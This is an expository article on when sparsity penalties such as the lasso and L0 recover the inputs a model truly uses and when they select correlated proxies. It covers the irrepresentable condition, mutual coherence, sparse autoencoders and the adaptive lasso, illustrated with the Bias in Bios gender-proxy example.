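# When Sparsity Penalties Find What a Neural Network Uses, and When They Pick Correlated Proxies

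## What a sparsity penalty does, and what counts as a true dependency

A sparsity penalty is a term added to the objective that a statistical model or a neural network minimises in training. The penalty grows with the number or the size of the parts in use, so when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with fewer active parts usually has the lower objective. Statisticians use such penalties to select a few variables from thousands. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use them to explain a network by a few words of its input or a few of its internal units. Whether the selected parts are the ones that matter depends a good deal on how the parts correlate with one another and on what "matter" means.

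Predicting occupations from biographies shows the difficulty. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence that names it. Most occupations lean towards one gender, so a word like "she" helps predict someone's job, as do words about the job itself. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers agreed with gender 87.4% of the time and with profession 61.9% of the time.

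Suppose someone trains a word-based classifier on those professors and nurses and adds a penalty for every word it uses. "She" separates the two groups, and "patient" may separate them nearly as well, but using one word incurs a smaller penalty than using both. The labels don't indicate which word is about the job and which is about the person.

### Why some coefficients become exactly zero

The simplest setting is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs:

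ŷ = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here xⱼ might be 1 if word j occurs in a biography and 0 if it does not, and the coefficient βⱼ is the amount that the word adds to the prediction. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, and on real data practically all of them come out different from zero. An L0 penalty adds a fixed charge for each coefficient that is not zero. This is the most literal way to ask for few parts, but in general it means a search through subsets of the variables, and thirty words already have more than a billion subsets. An L1 penalty charges for the summed absolute size of the coefficients instead, which makes the problem much easier to solve:

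minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. Tibshirani (1996) proposed it in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* as a middle way between two older methods, best-subset selection and ridge regression. Best-subset selection gives a short, readable model, but a small change in the data can produce a very different one. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero.

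Ridge and lasso differ in how much their penalties grow when a coefficient first moves away from zero. If one coefficient rises from zero to a tiny amount δ, the fit improves by roughly gδ, where g measures how strongly that variable correlates with the remaining errors. Lasso's L1 penalty grows by λδ, so if g is below λ, the penalty outweighs the improvement and the coefficient stays at exactly zero. Ridge's penalty grows in proportion to δ², which is negligible beside gδ when δ is small enough, so any remaining correlation moves the coefficient off zero.

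If the variables are uncorrelated and of unit length, the least-squares coefficients are 3, −1.5 and 0.4, and λ is 1, the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by 1, stopping if it reaches zero. This gives 2, −0.5 and 0. Ridge with the same λ halves them all, to 1.5, −0.75 and 0.2. An L0 penalty with a cut-off of 1 leaves 3 and −1.5 unchanged and sets 0.4 to zero. The lasso therefore selects variables but also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, leaving them too small in magnitude.

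A sparsity penalty is less reliable when variables are correlated. If "she" and "patient" occurred in exactly the same biographies, only the sum of their coefficients would affect the predictions. For a sum of 2, the L1 penalty would be the same whether the coefficients were 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. The L0 penalty would be lower if only one word were used, but it would be the same for either word. In real data the words don't match exactly, and small differences in fit determine which solution is chosen. The irrepresentable condition specifies how much correlation the lasso can handle by limiting how well the relevant variables can predict an irrelevant one.

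### Three things a selection may be meant to find

People can use the list of inputs that survive a sparsity penalty to answer three different questions. A biologist studying a drug response wants to know which genes cause it. An auditor wants to know which inputs a trained network uses. The network is fixed, so the penalty shapes only the auditor's explanation. An engineer who adds the penalty during training gets a new network, and may want to know which inputs that network uses.

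Statisticians usually assume that a linear rule with true coefficients produced the data. The support is the set of variables whose true coefficients are not zero, and support recovery means selecting exactly that set. If the lasso is fitted to labels from the world, the support describes the world, provided that the linear rule really holds there, while a lasso fitted to a network's own outputs describes the network. Whatever the lasso was fitted to, its coefficients show exactly which words the fitted lasso model itself uses, since a word with a coefficient of zero cannot change that model's predictions.

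So one selection can be right and wrong at once. Imagine that an ordinary network uses both "she" and "patient", and that a lasso classifier trained on the same labels keeps only "she". As an account of the lasso classifier the selection is perfect. It misses half of what the ordinary network uses. As an account of what makes someone a nurse it is simply wrong. (Even "patient" is no cause of anyone's profession. In a biography the causation runs from the job to the words, so the most one can ask for is the words that the job put there.)

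Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same split in experiments with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among a model's inputs. They compared an interventional version, which credits only inputs that the model uses, with an observational version, which also credits inputs correlated with those. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by credit and set up to ten of them, in order, to the average value. Using the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction. They then took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, and trained a lasso. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes. The lasso had kept some genes and dropped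 others correlated with them, including some of the causal ones, and the interventional ranking gave the dropped genes no credit.

### Dependency, and how it differs from correlation

To say what a network uses, one has to change something. A dependency of a given network is a part (an input, an activation or a feature) that changes the network's output when it alone is changed. Marks and colleagues write the size of the effect as

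m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where m is some measure of the output, x is the input, and "do" means that the experimenter sets part a to the value a′ by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. Their example compares "The teacher" with "The teachers". Run the network on the singular phrase, give one neuron the value it would have had on the plural, and see whether the preference for "is" over "are" shifts.

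De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a test of this sort on whole inputs. They removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other explicit gender markers, such as "she" for "he", and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with a classifier that used only which words occur, 12.2% with one that averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and 4.6% with a neural network, so all three classifiers depend on gender words. They add that the test doesn't show what a classifier would predict for a person of the other gender, whose biography might differ in many other ways.

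A proxy is a part that a method selects because it correlates with a true dependency or with the label, not because the network or process under study uses it. Whether a part is a proxy therefore depends on which network or process is being studied. Gender words are proxies for profession, but they are true dependencies of a classifier that uses them to predict profession. An explanation of such a classifier that lists "she" is correct, and replacing "she" with "patient" to make the list look more sensible would introduce an error.

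Recorded data alone is often not enough to distinguish dependency from correlation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A function returns its first input, x₁, and in the data the second input, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1, equally often. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Observational Shapley values assign ¼ of this surplus to each input, since either one alone determines the output. Interventional Shapley values assign ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂.

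At least four different rules would produce exactly the same records on these data, and their outputs would differ only when someone changes one input while holding the other fixed.

| Rule inside the network | Output when both inputs are 1 | After setting x₁ to 0 | After setting x₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Return x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return the average | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Return the larger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

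When two explanations fit the records equally well, no penalty can determine from the records which one is correct. It can only select one by another criterion, such as having fewer parts.

Intervention also has a drawback, because setting one of two matched inputs by hand creates a case that never occurs in the data, and the network's behaviour there may be of little interest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite side for risk management because impossible inputs can produce implausibly large attributions. Chen and colleagues hold that the choice depends on the application, which seems right, and they too favour intervention when the aim is to explain a particular model. The experimenter must also choose what replaces the original value.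 *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares two common forms of ablation (removing or replacing a part to see what changes), setting a component to zero and setting it to its average over a dataset, and treats them as different doses of the same intervention. An effect size is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

### When either of two parts would do

The last row of the table shows a problem with the definition. If the network returns the larger of two inputs and both are 1, changing either one alone to 0 does not affect the output, so neither counts as a dependency at that point, although changing both takes the output to 0. If both inputs start at 0, each counts as a dependency. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research inherits this problem from the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an event depends on a cause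 if the event would not have happened without that cause. When several causes are each sufficient, tests that change one at a time systematically miss them.

Trained networks contain such arrangements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help produce the right name. Removing all three lowers the 2.57-point margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

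In the intact network, a completely dormant backup can look just like a part that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove this for scores based on each part's own activation, gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They instead measure each candidate's effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scores 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model. The method requires someone to specify the main heads first.

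When two parts of a network are interchangeable, a sparsity penalty favors an explanation that leaves one out, because the shorter explanation predicts the output just as well. A test that changes both parts together will reveal the omission, but removing only the omitted part from the network will not.

### Where the penalty enters a neural network

Some sparsity penalties change the neural network itself, while others change only how it is described. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes between tools that extract features from an existing network and training methods that make the network itself sparse.

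Attention gives each word a weight and passes on the weighted sum of the words' internal representations. With softmax, the usual formula, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so a word can have very little weight but never exactly zero. Sparse attention either penalizes spread-out weights or replaces softmax with a formula that allows exact zeros. Training with either change produces a different network.

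A rationale is a short part of the input that a selector passes to a predictor, which receives nothing else. The penalty increases with the number of words selected, and often with how scattered they are. Selector and predictor usually train together, so the penalty again shapes the system that the rationale is supposed to explain. The selector reads the whole text, so its choice may depend on words it left out, even though the predictor cannot use them.

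A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the network alone. It takes the activations at some point inside a trained network and learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The vectors v are the dictionary directions, and the numbers f measure how active each one is on the current input. In the version Marks and colleagues use, training minimises the squared error of the reconstructed activation plus an L1 penalty on the f's, and the dictionary has 64 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. Their SAEs fail to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance. Each learned unit is a latent. A feature, in the strict sense, is a direction that the network itself uses, and a latent may or may not match one, though much of the literature calls both "features". The training objective favours accurate reconstruction and few active latents,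 but it has no term for whether later layers use a given latent, so that has to be tested by intervention.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, with the same kind of penalty on its active units. It therefore imitates a step of the network's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs activations. The original layer is unchanged, but researchers can run the transcoder in its place and study it instead. Even if the transcoder closely matches the layer's output on ordinary text, it may compute that output differently.

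The lasso itself can also describe a fixed network. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit it to recorded activations, including those of models that classify the biographies, to find which internal units predict which others. The method needs little compute because the fitting uses no interventions, but they report that some of the links it finds are spurious. In GPT-2 small, for example, it links a latent for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two appear in the same sentences.

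## When the lasso selects the right variables

The theorems on support recovery assume that a sparse linear rule produced the data:

y = Xβ + w

Here y lists n outcomes, w is random noise with standard deviation σ, and X is the design, with one row for each observation and one column for each of p variables. Only k of the p true coefficients differ from zero. The k variables they belong to form the support, S. Someone who runs the lasso knows y and X but not β, and minimises

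(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

This is the lasso objective from the previous section, except that it averages the squared errors over the observations, which keeps λ on the same scale as n grows. We also assume that each column has mean zero and mean square one. The intercept then drops out, and the average product of two columns is their correlation.

Most of the theorems require the lasso to get the signs of the coefficients right as well as the support. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) require this partly for technical reasons, but they also argue that a model with reversed signs hardly counts as correct.

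### Deriving the irrepresentable condition

At the lasso's minimum, no small change to any coefficient lowers the objective. For a coefficient at zero, this means that the variable's correlation with the remaining errors is no larger than λ. For any other coefficient, the gain in fit from a small change and the change in the penalty must cancel exactly. With xⱼ for column j and β̂ for the lasso's coefficients, this gives

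(1/n) xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ̂) = λ sign(β̂ⱼ) where β̂ⱼ ≠ 0

|(1/n) xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ̂)| ≤ λ where β̂ⱼ = 0

Now leave out the noise and suppose that the lasso has found the right answer, with only the variables in S active and all their signs correct. Let C_SS be the table of correlations among the relevant variables, and sign(β_S) the list of their signs, each +1 or −1. The equation for the active variables becomes C_SS(β_S − β̂_S) = λ sign(β_S), and solving it gives

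β̂_S = β_S − λ C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)

These are the true coefficients after shrinkage. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated, each coefficient simply moves towards zero by λ.

Shrinkage makes the predictions slightly wrong even without noise. The errors are X_S(β_S − β̂_S), which equals λ X_S C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S). An irrelevant variable j can stay at zero only if its correlation with these errors is at most λ in size. That correlation is λ C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S), where C_jS is the row of correlations between j and the relevant variables. Since λ appears on both sides, it cancels, leaving

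max |C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| ≤ 1, taken over every j outside S

This is the irrepresentable condition. C_jS measures how much the irrelevant variable j overlaps with each relevant variable, and C_SS⁻¹ corrects for the overlap among the relevant variables. Their product gives the coefficients from an ordinary regression of j on the relevant variables. The number inside the bars, q, is the sum of these coefficients after flipping the sign of each one whose variable lowers the outcome.

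*Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) gives an example with four relevant variables, uncorrelated with one another, and an irrelevant fifth that has correlation ρ with each of them. Regressing the fifth on the other four gives four coefficients of ρ. If all the true coefficients are positive, q is 4ρ, and the condition fails once ρ exceeds ¼. When ρ is ¼, the four relevant variables together explain only a quarter of the fifth's variance, so an irrelevant variable can violate the condition without being closely correlated with any relevant one. If two of the true coefficients are positive and two negative, the terms cancel and the condition holds for every possible ρ.

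With a single relevant variable, q is that variable's correlation with variable j, and its absolute value is below 1 unless the two are copies of each other. If "patient" were the only word with a nonzero true coefficient, the lasso could leave out "she" on noise-free data even if the two words almost always occurred together.

Several researchers reached the condition in different ways. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) studies signals that are exact combinations of a few elements from a fixed dictionary, which correspond to the columns of a design. Its exact recovery condition sums the absolute values of the regression coefficients, so it covers every pattern of signs. *Just Relax* (Tropp, 2006) extends the analysis to noisy signals. Tropp credits Fuchs with the formula for the shrunken coefficients and the proof that, without noise, a small enough λ recovers S exactly. *Corrigendum in "Just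 Relax"* (Tropp, 2009) closes a gap in the proof of the main lemma. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) found the version that depends on the signs for Gaussian variables and called it neighbourhood stability. Zhao and Yu proved the result for linear regression with more general noise and gave the condition its usual name.

### Noise, and why more data does not help

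Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, states what has to hold for a given design, a given λ and a given draw of the noise. For each irrelevant variable, the requirement is

|λqⱼ + vⱼ| ≤ λ

where vⱼ is the average product of the noise and the part of xⱼ that the relevant variables cannot predict. If qⱼ is exactly 1, any positive vⱼ breaks the inequality. A guarantee for noisy data therefore needs a margin η, with every qⱼ at most 1 − η in size, which leaves the noise ηλ of room. Zhao and Yu call this the strong irrepresentable condition. They prove that, for a fixed set of variables, the chance of selecting the right ones then tends to 1 as n grows, provided that λ shrinks at a suitable rate.

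They also prove a near converse. If qⱼ is 1 or more, the inequality can hold only if vⱼ is zero or negative. Since vⱼ is about equally likely to fall on either side of zero, the chance of success is at most about one half, even for someone who knows which answer to look for and tries every λ after seeing the data. When qⱼ is well above 1, λ must also be about as small as the noise term, and other irrelevant variables easily get in by chance when λ is that small.

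Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks vⱼ in proportion to 1/√n but doesn't shrink q, which depends only on correlations and signs. As n grows, the sample correlations converge to their population values, and if those values violate the condition, more data won't remove the violation. Changing λ doesn't help either, because the errors caused by shrinkage rise and fall with λ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that when |q| exceeds 1 and λ follows the rate in their theorem, the probability of leaving out all the irrelevant variables tends to zero.

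"Nearly necessary" is still the right description. If q stays below 1 but approaches it as n grows, the design satisfies the weaker condition that Zhao and Yu prove necessary, but not the strong one. Their proof of necessity also assumes a fixed number of variables, and they report that they could not meaningfully extend it to designs where that number grows with n.

Their simulations show how sharp the change is. They generated 100 designs with 32 variables, five of them relevant, and drew new noise 1,000 times for each design. For each draw, they searched every value of λ for a solution with the right variables and signs. The search nearly always succeeded when the largest q was below about 0.8 and hardly ever succeeded when it was above about 1.3. The condition failed in 67 of the 100 designs.

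Another simulation measured how often random correlation matrices satisfy the condition. The matrices came from a distribution that allows strong correlations, so the percentages apply to a difficult case, not to designs in general.

| Variables | Relevant variables | Tables that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 33.8% |
| 32 | 4 | 83.1% |
| 32 | 16 | 1.3% |
| 256 | 32 | 19.5% |
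| 256 | 64 | 0% |

### Large enough coefficients, a suitable λ and enough observations

The irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant variables out but doesn't ensure that the relevant ones stay in. The formula for the shrunken coefficients shows that, for them to stay in, each true coefficient must exceed the shrinkage applied to it by enough to allow for noise. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated, each coefficient must be larger than λ. Correlation among them can raise or lower this threshold for each variable.

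λ has to be large enough to keep out noise and small enough to retain the weakest relevant variable. The noise term vⱼ has a standard deviation of at most σ/√n, and the largest of p − k such terms is typically no more than about σ√(2 log(p − k)/n), where log is the natural logarithm. With σ = 1, 1,000 observations and 1,000 irrelevant variables, that is about 0.12. If the margin η is 0.5, a λ of 0.24 is large enough. If η is 0.05, λ has to be about 2.4, which may eliminate relevant variables with coefficients of 1 or 2. The lasso can therefore miss relevant variables at realistic sample sizes even when the design satisfies the irrepresentable condition.

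Meinshausen and Bühlmann found in a simulation that a strict penalty made the lasso miss many direct links between variables but report very few false ones. They simulated 1,000 variables with 1,747 direct links between pairs, took 600 observations, and ran a lasso for each variable with all the others as inputs. They set λ to make false connections between separate groups of variables unlikely. The method found 1,109 of the true links, missing more than a third, and reported only two false ones. They also prove that if a link's strength falls faster than λ as n grows, the lasso eventually misses it almost every time.

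The number of observations matters for another reason. Even if the variables are independent in the population, their correlations in a finite sample are not exactly zero, and with thousands of irrelevant variables some will match the relevant ones by accident. Wainwright works out how many observations make this harmless when the variables are independent and Gaussian. In that case q for each irrelevant variable varies around zero with a variance of about k/(n − k − 1). The largest of p − k such values is about √(2 log(p − k)) standard deviations from zero. Requiring it to stay below 1 gives

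n > 2k log(p − k) + k + 1

With 10,000 variables, the threshold is about 195 observations if 10 of them are relevant and about 1,940 if 100 are. The threshold grows only logarithmically with the total number of variables, so the lasso can work with far more variables than observations.

Wainwright proves that the threshold is sharp. If n exceeds it by any fixed proportion, the probability of success tends to 1 as the problem grows, given a suitable λ and large enough coefficients. If n falls short by any fixed proportion, the probability tends to 0 for every non-increasing choice of λ. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted threshold, and more steeply for larger problems.

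For correlated Gaussian variables, he gives an upper and a lower threshold, with a gap between them. The upper threshold is proportional to 1/η², where the margin η is now measured for the worst pattern of signs, so halving the margin quadruples the number of observations that the theorem guarantees is enough.

### Mutual coherence: a bound that needs only the design

The irrepresentable condition is impossible to check directly on real data because it depends on S and the signs of β, which the lasso is supposed to find. Mutual coherence (μ) depends only on the design. It is the largest absolute correlation between any two columns or, for a dictionary, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions.

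The bound follows from a worst-case calculation. An irrelevant variable's correlations with the k relevant ones add up to at most kμ in absolute value. Correcting for the overlap among the relevant variables can enlarge this by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). Hence

|q| ≤ kμ / (1 − (k − 1)μ)

and the right-hand side is below 1 whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

If μ is 0.1, the limit is 5.5, so the bound covers any five active variables with any signs. For five, |q| is at most 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. For six, the calculation gives 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so the guarantee no longer holds. At μ = 0.5, the bound covers only one active variable. In Tropp's noisy version, the lasso keeps every variable whose coefficient is larger in size than λ/(1 − (k − 1)μ), provided kμ is at most ½ and the noise is small enough relative to λ. For five variables at μ = 0.1, that threshold is 1.67λ.

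The bound doesn't use S, so it has to assume the worst about everything else. Take six relevant variables with positive coefficients and one irrelevant variable. If every correlation is +0.1, q is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4, and the condition holds comfortably. If every correlation is −0.1, q is −0.6/0.5, or −1.2, and the condition fails. Coherence μ is 0.1 in both cases, so μ alone can't give a better bound. Zhao and Yu construct designs like the second one for any k.

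A single pair of similar columns can make the bound useless for a whole design. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" for this reason and proposes cumulative coherence, the largest total of absolute correlations between one column and m others. Suppose the columns are ordered so that the correlation is 0.15 between neighbours and falls by a constant factor with each further step. The simple bound then covers three active variables, while the cumulative version covers any number because distant columns add almost nothing to the total.

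Zhao and Yu show that the irrepresentable condition holds for designs of this kind even when neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, where the coherence bound covers only models with one relevant variable. But the margin can be very thin. An irrelevant variable between two relevant neighbours with positive coefficients has a q of 1.8/1.81, or 0.994.

Coherence also has a floor when a dictionary contains more directions than the space has dimensions. Tropp gives the lower limit for N directions in d dimensions as

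μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

With 32,768 directions in 256 dimensions, μ is at least 0.062, so the bound covers at most eight active directions. The lasso may well recover larger combinations, but proving that it does requires more than coherence.

### Prediction, coefficient error and selection

A lasso can predict well, or estimate every coefficient closely, without selecting the right variables. The example with four relevant variables and an irrelevant fifth shows the difference. Suppose all four true coefficients are positive and ρ is not negative.

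| Aim | What it requires of the correlations | Range of ρ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions close to the true values | Nothing | Up to and including ½ |
| Coefficients close to the true ones | No small set of columns is close to linearly dependent | Below ½ |
| Exactly the right variables, with noise | The irrepresentable condition, with a margin | Below ¼ |

The lasso needs few assumptions to predict well because its solution minimizes the objective, so the objective is no higher there than at the true coefficients. Gauraha and Parui build their results on this inequality. When λ is at least as large as the strongest correlation between the noise and any variable, the inequality implies that the average squared difference between the lasso's predictions and the noise-free outcomes is at most 4λ Σⱼ|βⱼ|. The bound has no term for correlation between variables.

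Now let ρ be 0.4 and let all four true coefficients equal 1. Without noise, a lasso with λ = 0.06 gives the four relevant variables coefficients of 0.9 and the irrelevant one a coefficient of 0.1. The average squared prediction error is 0.018, less than half a percent of the outcome's variance. As λ falls, all five coefficients approach their true values, but the irrelevant variable's coefficient equals 1.67λ, so the lasso still selects that variable at every useful λ.

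Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, prove that this pattern is general. When the irrepresentable condition fails, no way of setting λ in advance as n grows makes the lasso's signs reliably correct. But if small sets of columns stay well away from linear dependence, the summed squared error of the coefficients is, with high probability, at most a constant times

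σ² k log(p) / n

Knowing S from the start could improve this rate by at most the logarithmic factor. The lasso then keeps every relevant variable whose coefficient is large enough, adds irrelevant ones with small coefficients, and selects at most a constant multiple of k variables in total. The selected set is still a useful shortlist, and one way to remove irrelevant variables is to drop those with the smallest coefficients.

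Their result shows that a good λ exists, but computing it requires knowledge of the noise level and the design that people rarely have. The result also doesn't apply when variables are linearly dependent. At ρ = ½ the fifth variable is exactly half the sum of the other four, and as λ approaches zero the lasso drops all four and gives the fifth a coefficient of 2, so its predictions are almost perfect even though every coefficient is wrong.

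Choosing λ by cross-validation, the usual method, makes correct selection even harder. Cross-validation fits the lasso on part of the data and picks the λ that best predicts the rest. Meinshausen and Bühlmann analyse the λ with the lowest expected prediction error, which cross-validation is meant to estimate, in a very easy setting where the target correlates with one variable and everything else is independent. The irrepresentable condition holds there with the largest possible margin. Yet with this λ, the probability of selecting the wrong set tends to 1 as the numbers of observations and variables grow. A penalty strong enough to exclude every irrelevant variable also shrinks the relevant coefficient, and that shrinkage increases prediction error more than including a few irrelevant variables with tiny coefficients does. A larger λ selects correctly in the same setting but predicts less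 accurately.

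## How a correlated proxy wins, and how statisticians correct for it

Three variables are enough for the lasso to select the wrong one. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let

y = x₁ + x₂

without noise. A third variable, x₃, also has variance 1 and correlates at 0.6 with each of the others, but it plays no part in producing y. For instance, x₃ could be 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + e, where e is independent of the rest and has variance 0.28. Regressing x₃ on the two relevant variables gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6. The irrepresentable quantity q is therefore 1.2, and the condition fails.

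### The lasso solution

With unlimited data, the lasso minimises

½(β − β\*)ᵀΣ(β − β\*) + λ Σⱼ|βⱼ|

where β\* = (1, 1, 0) holds the true coefficients and Σ is the table of correlations. Since x₁ and x₂ play the same role, they get the same coefficient, a. Let c be the coefficient of x₃. While both are positive, each variable's correlation with the remaining errors must equal λ:

(1 − a) − 0.6c = λ, for x₁ and for x₂

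1.2(1 − a) − c = λ, for x₃

Putting 1 − a = λ + 0.6c into the second equation leaves 0.28c = 0.2λ, so

c = 0.714λ and a = 1 − 1.429λ

At λ = 0.7, a reaches zero. Above that, only x₃ has a nonzero coefficient, c = 1.2 − λ, which reaches zero at λ = 1.2. The true variables keep zero coefficients over that range because their correlation with the errors, 0.28 + 0.6λ, is smaller than λ.

| λ | Coefficient of x₁ and of x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ |
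|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| 0.4 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lasso selects the proxy because it can partly replace two variables at once with a smaller total penalty. Starting from the true coefficients, adding ε to the coefficient of x₃ and subtracting 0.6ε from each of the others lowers the penalty by 0.2λε. It raises the prediction error by only 0.14ε², since the predictions change by only εe. The sum of the penalty and the error keeps falling until ε reaches 0.714λ. Zhao and Yu give the same explanation in terms of shrinkage, saying that the lasso shrinks the true coefficients too much and picks up correlated variables to compensate.

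If y is x₁ − x₂ instead, the lasso leaves out the proxy x₃. Adding ε to the coefficient of x₃ still means subtracting 0.6ε from the other two, but the coefficient of x₂ is now −1, so subtracting moves it further from zero. The penalty on x₂ rises by as much as the penalty on x₁ falls, and q is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The lasso then gives coefficients of 1 − λ, −(1 − λ) and 0 for every λ below 1. Zhao and Yu tested both cases on 1,000 noisy observations, with a proxy that had a correlation of ⅔ with each true variable. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the proxy first and never dropped it as λ fell, but when they were −2 and 3, a suitable λ excluded it.

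### Too small a budget, or too loose a tolerance

An L0 penalty doesn't shrink anything, so it avoids this particular mistake. It can still select the proxy if it allows too few variables.

| Variables allowed to predict y | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 50% |
| x₃ alone | 72% |
| x₃ with x₁, or x₃ with x₂ | 78% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 100% |

The best single variable is the proxy, x₃, and the best two are the true pair, x₁ and x₂. The same happens with a fixed penalty for each variable. If the loss is half the mean squared error, any penalty between 0.28 and 0.72 selects x₃ alone, and any smaller penalty selects x₁ and x₂.

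A tolerance for error has the same effect as a budget. The shortest list that explains at least 70% of the variance is x₃ alone. Explaining 75% takes a second variable, but x₃ with x₁ is enough. Above 78%, only the true pair qualifies. A short explanation that reproduces most of an output may therefore consist of proxies, and telling them from the true variables can depend on the last fifth of the variance.

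L0 can avoid the proxy in cases where L1 selects it. If the true coefficients are 3 and 1, x₁ alone explains 90% of the variance and x₃ only 58%, so L0 selects a true variable even when limited to one variable. But the signs are the same as before, so q is still 1.2 and the lasso still gives x₃ a coefficient of 0.714λ when λ is small.

With noise, best-subset selection also needs the wrong sets to fit noticeably worse than the right one. In *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence*, Guo, Zhu and Fan (2020) measure this gap with an identifiability margin. For each wrong set of the correct size, they take the part of the true signal's variance that the set can't explain and divide it by the number of irrelevant variables in the set. The margin is the smallest of these ratios. They prove that best-subset selection finds the right set with high probability when the margin exceeds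 a constant times σ² log(p)/n.

In the three-variable example, x₃ and x₁ together leave 0.44 of the signal's variance of 2 unexplained, so the margin is 0.44. If x₃ correlated at 0.7 with each true variable instead of 0.6, the margin would be 0.039, and the theorem would require about eleven times as many observations. *Understanding Best Subset Selection* (2023) likewise finds that strong correlation between true and irrelevant variables makes the margin very small. Correlation among the irrelevant variables does not have this effect. In one example, 98 irrelevant variables are all correlated with one another but not with the two true variables, and the signal strength required by Guo and colleagues' condition does not rise.

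This theorem assumes that the support size is known. Guo and colleagues also prove that when the budget is too large, the selected set contains every true variable along with some irrelevant ones, but this requires a stronger signal the more the budget exceeds the true size. There is no such guarantee for a budget that is too small.

The subset search takes a lot of computation, but it has become more practical. Guo and colleagues cite an optimisation method that finds near-optimal subsets within minutes for hundreds of observations and thousands of variables. Another option, which needs less computation and worked in Zhao and Yu's simulations, is to use the lasso to shortlist variables and then run the subset search on the shortlist. In the example, this succeeds if the lasso step uses λ = 0.1, because all three variables are shortlisted, but fails if it uses λ = 0.8, because only x₃ is.

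### Shrinking large coefficients less

Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, keeps the L1 penalty but charges variables at different rates. An ordinary regression supplies a first estimate of each coefficient. A second fit then penalises coefficient j by λwⱼ|βⱼ|, where

wⱼ = 1 / |first estimate of βⱼ|^γ

and γ is a positive number, such as 1. Suppose the first estimates in the example are 1, 1 and 0.05. With γ = 1, the weights are 1, 1 and 20. Moving ε onto x₃ now costs 20λε and saves 1.2λε, so x₃ stays out.

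Zou proves that, for a fixed number of variables and a suitable λ, the probability that the adaptive lasso selects exactly the support tends to 1 as the number of observations grows, even without the irrepresentable condition. Zou then simulated three relevant variables, correlated at −0.39 with one another and at 0.23 with an irrelevant fourth. This design violates the condition for every pattern of signs. With 300 observations, the lasso found the right set at some value of λ in 53 of 100 datasets, and the adaptive lasso with γ = 1 found it in all 100. With 60 observations and more noise, the lasso found it in 55 and the adaptive lasso in 67.

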